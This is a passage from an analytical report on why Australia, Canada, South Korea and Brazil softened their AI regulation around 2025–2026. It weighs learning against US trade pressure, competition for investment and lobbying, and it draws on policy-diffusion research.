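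*Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026), a critical review for the consumer group Public Citizen, notes that USTR listed the EU's AI Act as a trade barrier in both 2025 and 2026. The 2026 list also included AI policies in five other jurisdictions, mostly, according to St. Louis, because they built up local AI industries, as Japan's subsidies do. Other governments could infer that a law resembling the EU's might attract the same complaint, which would give them a reason for caution even where Washington had made no demand. But the listings are much weaker evidence of coercion than the threat over Canada's tax.

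### Data centres and AI companies as the prize

A government might also soften its AI rules because it wants data centres, research laboratories or the head offices of AI companies. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes how this competition could work. When a country regulates an activity, a company can comply, leave the market, or move the activity abroad and keep serving the same customers. The host country then has a reason to keep its rules light, because it gains jobs and exports while other countries bear the harm. Ireland attracted technology companies in this way, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. A country that loses out can apply its own law to products supplied from abroad.

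Rules that apply to every company selling in a country, wherever it builds its products, should have little effect on where companies build. If Australia required makers of hiring software to test it, a developer with Australian customers would have the same duty whether it trained the software in Sydney or Texas. Dropping the duty would make it more profitable to sell the software in Australia, but it would not make the country a better place for a data centre. A large developer might still favour countries whose governments it finds friendly, and a start-up might prefer to launch at home without the cost of testing.

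Copyright gives companies more reason to move. Lancieri and colleagues recount that Google scanned books in the United States, where courts accepted this as fair use, and then offered the resulting search service in Europe. Google avoided liability in Europe because the copying took place elsewhere. An AI developer could likewise train a model wherever copyright law is loosest. A government competing for data centres would therefore do better to relax its copyright, energy or tax rules than its rules on hiring software.

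Australia did almost the reverse. In 2025 it dropped the guardrails, most of which would have had little effect on where companies build. Then, in its standards of July 2026, it promised tougher terms on copyright and grid connections. This does not look like an attempt to attract data centres through lighter rules, although Australia may have thought companies would accept the conditions to get its land and energy.

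Canada has used public money to compete for investment. Its 2024 budget set aside C$2.4 billion for AI, most of it for computing power and infrastructure. The 2025 budget included C$925.6 million for computing infrastructure, of which C$800 million came from earlier allocations, according to *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (2025), a Canadian Press report on paNOW.

Politicians have cited investment as a reason both to pass AI laws, as Canada's industry minister did in 2023, and to avoid broad ones, as Australia's prime minister did in July 2026. Both arguments are predictions about how investors will respond, so they don't show what investors did. Either prediction could be right about a particular law, since companies may like clear rules and dislike expensive ones.

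There is little direct evidence that AI rules have moved investment. Lancieri and colleagues argue from historical examples in other fields and do not measure AI investment. The International Trade Administration told American companies that South Korea "remains attractive" because its government combines regulation with industrial support and a transition period. This is weak evidence against the fear that any general AI law drives companies away, because the agency's job is to encourage exports and it gives no figures. The effect would be hard to measure because a data centre's location also depends on electricity, land, taxes and nearby customers, and governments often change several of these at once.

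The best evidence of competition comes from Canada. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada would not act alone if the United States and China were not interested in governing AI. He named the rivals, and Canada changed its policy after Trump revoked the Biden order, as the competition explanation requires. Solomon also told the Canadian Press that he wanted a "sweet spot" between the American and Chinese approaches and what he considered European over-regulation. His remark about Europe could reflect learning, but the Canadian Press article quotes no results of European regulation to support it.

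### Whether the softening came before the pressure

A government cannot have changed its policy in response to a threat that nobody had yet made or expected. The main decisions fall in this order:

| Softer decision | Relevant US action before it | Relevant US action after it |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's Senate weakens and passes its bill, late 2024 | Trump's election, for the last changes | Section 301 investigation, July 2025 |
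| South Korea passes a light law, December 2024 | Trump's election | Tariffs and digital demands, 2025 |
| Canada's bill lapses, January 2025 | Trump's election | Tariffs, 2025 |
| Canada's new minister rules out reviving it, mid-2025 | Tariffs; Vice President JD Vance's speech against AI regulation in Paris | Wider Section 301 plans, 2026 |
| South Korea promises a year without fines, 12 November 2025 | Tariffs; Trump's threat over digital rules, 25 August | Joint fact sheet, 13 November |
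| Australia drops its guardrails, 2 December 2025 | Tariffs; the same August threat | Trade barriers list and Greer's demands, 2026 |
| Brazil's Chamber misses its planned vote, 27 May 2026 | Section 301 investigation | Findings, 1 June; tariff, 15 July |

Trade pressure does not easily explain the first three rows. Before Trump returned to office, South Korea had chosen low fines and no bans, and Brazil's senators had removed social media algorithms from their high-risk list. Legislators could have anticipated US pressure after the US election in November 2024, but Brazil's rapporteur had started weakening the bill months earlier, and Canada's bill had been stuck in committee since 2023.

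The timing of South Korea's fine-free period fits either explanation. On 25 August 2025, the day he met President Lee Jae Myung in Washington, Trump threatened to retaliate against countries with new digital regulations. South Korea's science ministry raised the possibility of a grace period the following month and promised one on 12 November, a day before the joint fact sheet. But calls for a delay had already begun in April, and the decree's lateness was reason enough for a delay. The ministry's compute threshold, which spared Korean developers, also seems an unlikely choice if the ministry was mainly trying to please Washington, though the EU's lower threshold would have covered more American models.

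Washington had a clearer effect on South Korea's platform bill, which was one of Lee's campaign promises and concerned the kind of rule named in the fact sheet. After the November agreement, the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun expected the government and ruling party to put the bill on hold.

Canada's softening came after Vance's speech and the first tariffs, but began before Trump broke off the talks over the digital tax. Observers the Canadian Press interviewed thought American pressure mattered. Paul Samson, president of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, said Canada was "a little bit shy" about international AI governance because of Trump and the large technology companies. Heidi Tworek, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the Trump administration's attitude made regulation harder to pass, but added that the Canadian government was more concerned with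 innovation anyway. In June 2026 Canada nevertheless introduced a bill that would allow large fines against social media and chatbot companies, many of them American.

Australia resisted on several subjects that Washington had complained about. Its social media ban for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025, eight days after the government dropped the AI guardrails. On 13 August 2026 it introduced a bill to make large platforms pay for news, over the objections of the American business group NFTC (2026). In November it announced binding rules for frontier AI companies. A government afraid of Washington would probably have given up the policies that Washington named first. Ministers might have given up the guardrails, which drew less public attention, to protect the social media ban, but that explanation would need evidence from the trade talks.

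Brazil's missed vote is the most suspicious case, because it fell five days before USTR's findings. Deputies had good reason not to provoke Washington in the weeks before the tariff, but their report was also unfinished and an election was coming. The president's party does not seem to have considered AI legislation too dangerous, since the executive introduced a bill to create the AI regulator in December 2025, five months into the investigation. US pressure may have contributed to the delay, but the known dates are not enough to distinguish its effect from that of domestic politics.

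The explanations overlap most in the second half of 2025. In August the European standards bodies missed their second deadline, Trump made his threat, and Australia's Productivity Commission called for a pause in the guardrails. The European Commission's proposal to postpone the high-risk duties came between South Korea's promise and Australia's decision. Companies lobbied for lighter rules throughout. Learning from Europe, fear of tariffs, competition with a deregulating United States and domestic lobbying would each have led to softer rules in those months.

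American pressure may also have reached these countries through Europe. The EU's official reason for the postponement, that standards and guidance were late, is credible. But the US government had already named the AI Act as a trade barrier, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the Canadian Press that the EU had taken criticism of over-regulation seriously. If American complaints influenced the postponement, a government that treated it as evidence against the law would have been responding partly to American pressure.

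### Whether middle powers could resist together

CERRE argues that the EU should form a "credible countermodel" with middle powers, based on a shared approach to risk, basic rights and trade in AI, instead of trying to build an AI empire like the American or Chinese one. It proposes combining moderate regulation with competition law and support for open models to reduce the power of a few foreign companies. It thinks the EU's simplified AI Act is now close enough in substance to middle powers' policies to make this possible, even though most of them prefer guidance to statutes.

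The EU would bring a large market and competition powers that a country such as Canada lacks. Smaller members would avoid duplicating work on testing and infrastructure. Acting together could also make threats less effective, because tariffs on one middle power cost American importers much less than tariffs on a dozen economies at once. A company that can withhold a product from Australia with little loss would find it harder to withhold it from the whole group.

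Washington can weaken such a group by offering its members separate deals. In the joint fact sheet, the United States promises South Korea semiconductor tariffs no less favourable than those it may later offer a comparably large chip exporter. South Korea was thus bargaining for its position relative to its competitors. The fact sheet also covers American troops, nuclear deterrence and approval for nuclear-powered submarines. A partnership on AI rules could not replace these, so South Korea would have a strong reason to settle on its own.

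CERRE's plan also relies on the kind of policy that the US government objects to most. The EU's main tool against concentrated power is its competition regime for digital platforms, and by St. Louis's count the 2026 trade barriers list included nine jurisdictions' digital competition laws. In July 2026 Trump announced an investigation of the EU over its fines on American technology companies (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026)). Middle powers that joined the EU's effort could therefore face threats they had so far avoided.

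The members would also compete with one another for investment. Lancieri and colleagues forecast fragmentation with occasional cooperation. They expect countries with similar interests to form clubs, but think the stakes are high enough to push governments back towards protecting their own industries. Even the four middle powers that CERRE names differ in how much they depend on American trade and how far they want to regulate.

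Canada signed AI agreements with the EU, Germany and Britain in December 2025, but these were memorandums of understanding and did not commit Canada to a law like the AI Act. Samson said representatives of other countries had told him they wanted Canada to lead more on international AI governance but could not say so in public.

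## Studies that separate learning from copying

Four countries are too few to separate learning statistically from copying, competition and coercion. Researchers studying other policies have had far more decisions to compare, mostly by American states and cities, but they still disagree about how often governments learn from one another. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter wrote that systematic evidence of such learning "has been limited" despite decades of study. Gilardi (2010) thought this assessment might be too pessimistic but agreed that learning had been particularly hard to demonstrate.

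### Why the spread of a policy does not prove learning

In Volden, Ting and Carpenter's two-period model, a government can keep its existing policy, whose quality it knows, or try a new one. Everyone can see whether the new policy leans left or right, but its quality is unknown until a government tries it. A far-left government adopts a left-wing policy whether or not it is likely to work. A moderate government weighs politics against performance, so it may try the new policy and return to the old one if the results are bad.

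One version of the model lets governments see only their own results, while the other lets them see everyone's. Seeing everyone's results makes governments less willing to go first, since each can wait for another to take the risk. But similar governments tend to make similar choices, so a policy can seem to spread from one to another even when none can see the others' results.

Governments sometimes act even when they have an incentive to wait. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) found that countries' climate efforts tend to rise together, although free-riding would predict the opposite. Melnick's explanation is that countries learn from each other's policies whether such policies succeed and pay off economically.

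Shipan and Volden mention a case in which many governments acted at once because of a deadline. North Carolina banned new local smoking rules but gave localities three months to pass their own before the ban took effect. They passed 89 in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before. Three months was too short for anyone to study the results of the new rules.

Clusters of adoptions can therefore mislead researchers, as Adam confirmed in a computer simulation. Adam suggests looking instead for policies that keep changing while the politics stay stable. By that measure Australia is the most interesting of the four countries, because the same governing party proposed mandatory guardrails, dropped them and then announced binding rules for frontier companies within 26 months. But the last change followed a security breach in Australia, so the government may have been learning from its own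 experience instead of another country's.

### Children's health insurance in American states

Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, came closer to observing learning by considering whether policies worked. He studied the changes American states made between 1998 and 2001 to the Children's Health Insurance Program, which gives them federal money to insure children in families with modest incomes and lets them choose many of the details.

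*Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* (Gilardi and Füglister 2008) explains the method, which compares states in pairs. For each pair and year, Volden recorded whether one state adopted a feature the other already had, such as the same eligibility threshold, benefits or waiting period. States did so in about 10 per cent of cases. Volden then tested which kinds of state the others moved towards.

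States were more likely to follow successful programmes than failing ones, and they tended to follow states with similar politics, populations and budgets. Evidence of success mattered most for changes that lowered a programme's costs, and for changes made by legislatures instead of agencies. If AI policy works the same way, governments will learn faster which duties they can drop than which they should add. Because lobbyists also want duties dropped, an observer could easily mistake this learning for giving in to them.

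In *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?*, Boehmke (2009) identified a flaw in the usual version of this method. Suppose four states independently pass the same law, one each year. When the last one acts, it becomes more similar to the other three, which the method counts as three imitations although there were none. Any trait that the earlier states share, such as wealth, may then look like a reason for imitating them. Boehmke suggested leaving out pairs of states that already have the same policy, since neither can move towards the other. Gilardi and Füglister think the problem was less serious for Volden's study, because the insurance programmes differed in several ways and states did not all move in one direction.

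The flaw would be serious in a study that recorded only whether each country had a general AI law. Such a study would count South Korea as imitating the EU just because it legislated second, even though its government had put such a law on its agenda before the EU proposed one.

Researchers also have to decide what success means. In their study of health insurance subsidies in the 26 Swiss cantons, Gilardi and Füglister predicted how generous each canton would be from its premiums, its share of recipients and its use of federal money. They measured a canton's success by how far its payments exceeded the prediction, but acknowledged that not every canton aims to be generous. Agreeing on a measure would be even harder for AI law. If a rule led a company to withdraw a hiring tool, some people would call that protection and others a loss of innovation.

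### Smoking rules in 675 American cities

Shipan and Volden tried to measure all four mechanisms of diffusion. They followed the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to cigarettes. They chose a countable sign of each mechanism and first tested its effect separately:

| Mechanism | What they counted | Effect on the odds that a city adopts a rule |
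|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population living under such local rules | 49% higher for every 10 percentage points |
| Competition | Population of nearby cities without the rule, relative to the city's own | 33% lower for an increase of one standard deviation |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest bigger city already had the rule | About three times as high |
| Coercion | A state law on the same subject; a state ban on local rules | 26% lower; 94% lower |

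Testing the mechanisms together reduced the estimated effect of imitation by more than half, but the effect of learning by only about a fifth. Much of the apparent imitation of bigger neighbours was learning from cities across the state.

Shipan and Volden also separated the mechanisms by how long their effects lasted. A city that copies for prestige should do so quickly or not at all, while evidence about results stays useful for years. When they used conditions two years earlier to predict adoptions, the imitation effect was about half as large, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

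Smaller cities copied more than larger ones. A city of 50,000 people had 59 per cent higher odds of adopting a rule if its nearest bigger city had one, compared with 34 per cent for a city of 500,000. Larger cities responded more to the record across their state. Competition mattered little to cities above about 150,000, but state coercion worked on both large and small cities.

Middle powers are hard to classify as either large or small cities. South Korea has expert staff, as a large city does, but its market is small compared with the EU's. Large American cities usually have both more people and more capable governments, so the study cannot show which of these makes a government less likely to copy.

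The study's main weakness is its measure of learning. Shipan and Volden had no data on how well each city's smoking rules worked, so they measured only the opportunity to learn. They defend this choice by noting that cities seldom repealed the rules and that health researchers found them effective. A city that saw many others keep a rule could reasonably infer that it worked. Governments cannot draw the same inference about AI law, because the EU has postponed the main duties in its AI Act, Canada's bill lapsed and President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order.

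### What officials notice and ignore

Butler, Volden, Dynes and Shor (2017), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, used experiments in national surveys to study whether officials want evidence. They described other cities' zoning and home foreclosure policies to American municipal officials and offered them a chance to learn more. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less willing to learn about it. Stressing the policy's success, or its adoption by members of the official's own party elsewhere, could overcome this reluctance.

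The experiments measured officials' interest in information and did not track how they later voted. Still, they suggest that a minister who already thinks Europe over-regulates will be slow to ask how well its rules are working. Clear success might change that minister's mind, but the EU cannot show that its high-risk duties have succeeded until they apply.

Party loyalty may also have become more important, at least in the United States. DellaVigna and Kim (2022), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, examined more than 700 state policies over seven decades. Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had adopted it, but since then it has been whether politically similar states have.

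DellaVigna and Kim's clearest example is Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. When the federal government offered to pay almost all the cost of expanding it, Republican states tended to delay, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit. Party politics had not predicted which states would join first when Medicaid began in the 1960s. DellaVigna and Kim could not observe how well each policy worked, so they cannot say how much evidence of success influenced the states. But they found that a party became more likely to pass its own laws after gaining full control of a state government, which fits a change of priorities better than new evidence.

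Even officials who want to learn take shortcuts. Kurt Weyland's *Bounded Rationality and Policy Diffusion* (2007) studies pension and health reforms in five Latin American countries, including the spread of Chile's private pensions. It draws on three mental shortcuts from psychology. Availability leads people to notice a vivid or nearby example and neglect others. Representativeness leads them to read too much into a short run of success. Anchoring keeps their later changes close to the model they started from.

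All three mental shortcuts could have affected AI policy. Officials had good reasons to read the AI Act, but its prominence may also explain why they paid less attention to Chinese rules that had been in force longer. Canada funded a safety institute when the British one was five months old. Brazil's ban on social scoring still follows the Commission's 2021 draft. Weyland was able to interview reformers about how they reached their decisions. Without similar evidence about AI policy, mental shortcuts are only one plausible explanation.

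### How researchers measure copied text

Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2019), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, compared the wording of American state laws on the same subjects. Less professional legislatures, which have fewer staff and less time, copied more from other states' laws, as one would expect if limited capacity leads to copying. But a copied passage is not necessarily a mistake, because a legislature with few staff might still study a law carefully and decide that the original wording is good.

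A common measure of similar wording is cosine similarity. A program lists how often each word occurs in two texts, multiplies the matching counts, adds the products, and adjusts for the length of each list:

similarity = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the number of times word *i* occurs in each text. The result is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

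The sentences "Providers must assess risks" and "Providers must ignore risks" each have four words and share three, so their similarity is 3 ÷ (2 × 2), or 0.75, even though the duties are opposite. Programs that search for long identical sequences of words are better at finding pasted passages, but they miss ideas that a drafter has rephrased. Researchers therefore need to read the matches as well as count them.

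For AI law, this method would suit Brazil better than South Korea. Portuguese is an official EU language, so a researcher could compare the Brazilian bill directly with the Portuguese version of the AI Act. The Korean law would have to be translated, and the translator's choices would affect the score. A researcher could also compare each article of the Brazilian bill with the Commission's 2021 proposal, the member states' 2022 position and the final Act. If an article matched only the earliest version, its drafters probably worked from that text and did not update it. The researcher would first have to remove passages that the bill and the Act both took from a common source, such as the OECD's definition of AI.

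Text analysis can also detect influence before a legislature votes. *Policy Diffusion*, by Gilardi, Shipan and Wüest, examines how people in American states described smoking restrictions. Some of the descriptions used in a state could be predicted from how common the restrictions already were in the states that tended to influence it. A similar study of parliamentary debates on AI could include countries that never passed an AI law.

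### How researchers compare provisions

Laws in different languages are easier to compare by content than by wording. In *The Global Dominance of European Competition Law Over American Antitrust Law*, Bradford, Chilton, Linos and Weaver (2019) used a large dataset of countries' competition statutes to see whether each resembled EU or US law more. Only provisions on which the two models differ are useful in such a comparison. If the EU and the United States both ban price-fixing, another country's ban doesn't show which one it followed.

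One study found that other countries had followed EU competition law more widely than American law. It attributes this partly to the EU's promotion of its rules through trade agreements, and partly to an administrative model that is easy to copy. Trade agreements involve some pressure or reward, and copying an easy model is convenient, so the spread of EU law does not show that other governments had compared the results of the two systems.

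The same method gives a mixed answer for South Korea's AI law. The law's overall design, a general statute with special duties for listed uses, follows the European model, while its compute threshold matches Biden's order. A simple count would give each one point, although the design affects many more companies than the threshold does. Researchers have to decide how to weight each provision, and another team might reasonably choose different weights.

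*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) codes five AI laws, bills and orders from the EU, the United States, Canada, China and Brazil on eleven criteria, including enforcement, penalties, public consultation and whether the rules target a technology or its uses. The researchers interviewed regulators and independent experts, and chose criteria they could apply without too much personal judgement. They group Canada and Brazil with the EU because all three regulate both the technology and its uses, while the Chinese and American texts focus on the technology.

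None of the eleven criteria measures what a law achieved. Three of the five texts were not in force by December 2026, so their enforcement scores reflect only planned enforcement. Schwab and colleagues' mapping of 20 jurisdictions also coded provisions rather than outcomes, so neither study can show whether a country borrowed the parts that worked. Frankenreiter's study of privacy policies came closer to measuring a law's effects by comparing what companies promised before and after the GDPR took effect.

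### Whether borrowed law works

*Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2003) did examine results, though for whole legal systems. It compared how effective legal institutions were in modern times across 49 countries, using measures such as the rule of law and the quality of courts. Some of these countries had developed their own law, while others had received it from abroad, often through colonial rule.

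Legal institutions worked better where a country had adapted foreign law to local conditions or where people already knew its basic principles. How a country received its law mattered more than whether that law was originally English, French, German or Scandinavian. The likely reason is that people use courts and rules they understand, which gives lawyers and judges an incentive to improve them.

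This finding supports the liability rules in Brazil's AI bill, which use consumer law that Brazilian judges have applied for decades. It counts against relying on a concept that local courts have never used, such as South Korea's "AI business operator", which the ministry had to explain through guidelines. But countries able to adapt foreign law may have had stronger institutions to begin with, which could explain part of the result. A single AI statute in a modern democracy is also very different from a legal system introduced by an empire. The study is therefore a reason to adapt borrowed rules to local institutions, but it does not show how much better an adapted AI law would work.

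### Which findings apply to AI law

The findings about officials probably apply most directly, because they depend little on the technology. Ministers who dislike regulation will still tend to ignore its successes, and legislatures with few staff will find it easier to copy. Volden's result suggests that evidence can influence legislators when it is clear and the programmes are similar. A regulator that wants others to learn from its AI law should therefore publish what each duty cost and what it prevented.

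The effect sizes do not apply to AI laws. Shipan and Volden had more than 32,000 observations, because each city counted once a year for each type of rule until it adopted one. Fifty American states form 2,450 pairs a year when each can follow any other, while the EU and the four middle powers form only 20. Only a few countries outside the EU, including South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, have general AI laws in force that impose binding duties, and a statistical model cannot separate four motives with so few adoptions. Studying individual provisions would add observations, but provisions in the same law are not independent, because the same people negotiated them together. For now, tests based on documents and dates, like the four applied to the country cases, are more useful than a regression.

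American states also share a constitution and a language and have similar political institutions, so a programme that works in one has a fair chance of working in another. South Korea and Brazil differ from the EU and from each other much more than American states do. A Brazilian official could learn from Europe that companies need technical standards before they can comply, but would learn less about how a Brazilian judge will treat a claim for damages.

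Technical change further limits what governments can learn. Tobacco smoke in a restaurant was much the same in 1980 and 2000, so an old study of a smoking ban remained useful. A 2029 study of the EU's hiring rules may describe software employers have already replaced, and a compute threshold can become outdated as developers find other ways to improve their models. Evidence about administration should last longer. South Korea's difficulty dividing duties between developers and resellers, and Europe's late standards, would be relevant to a new AI law even if every product on the market had changed.
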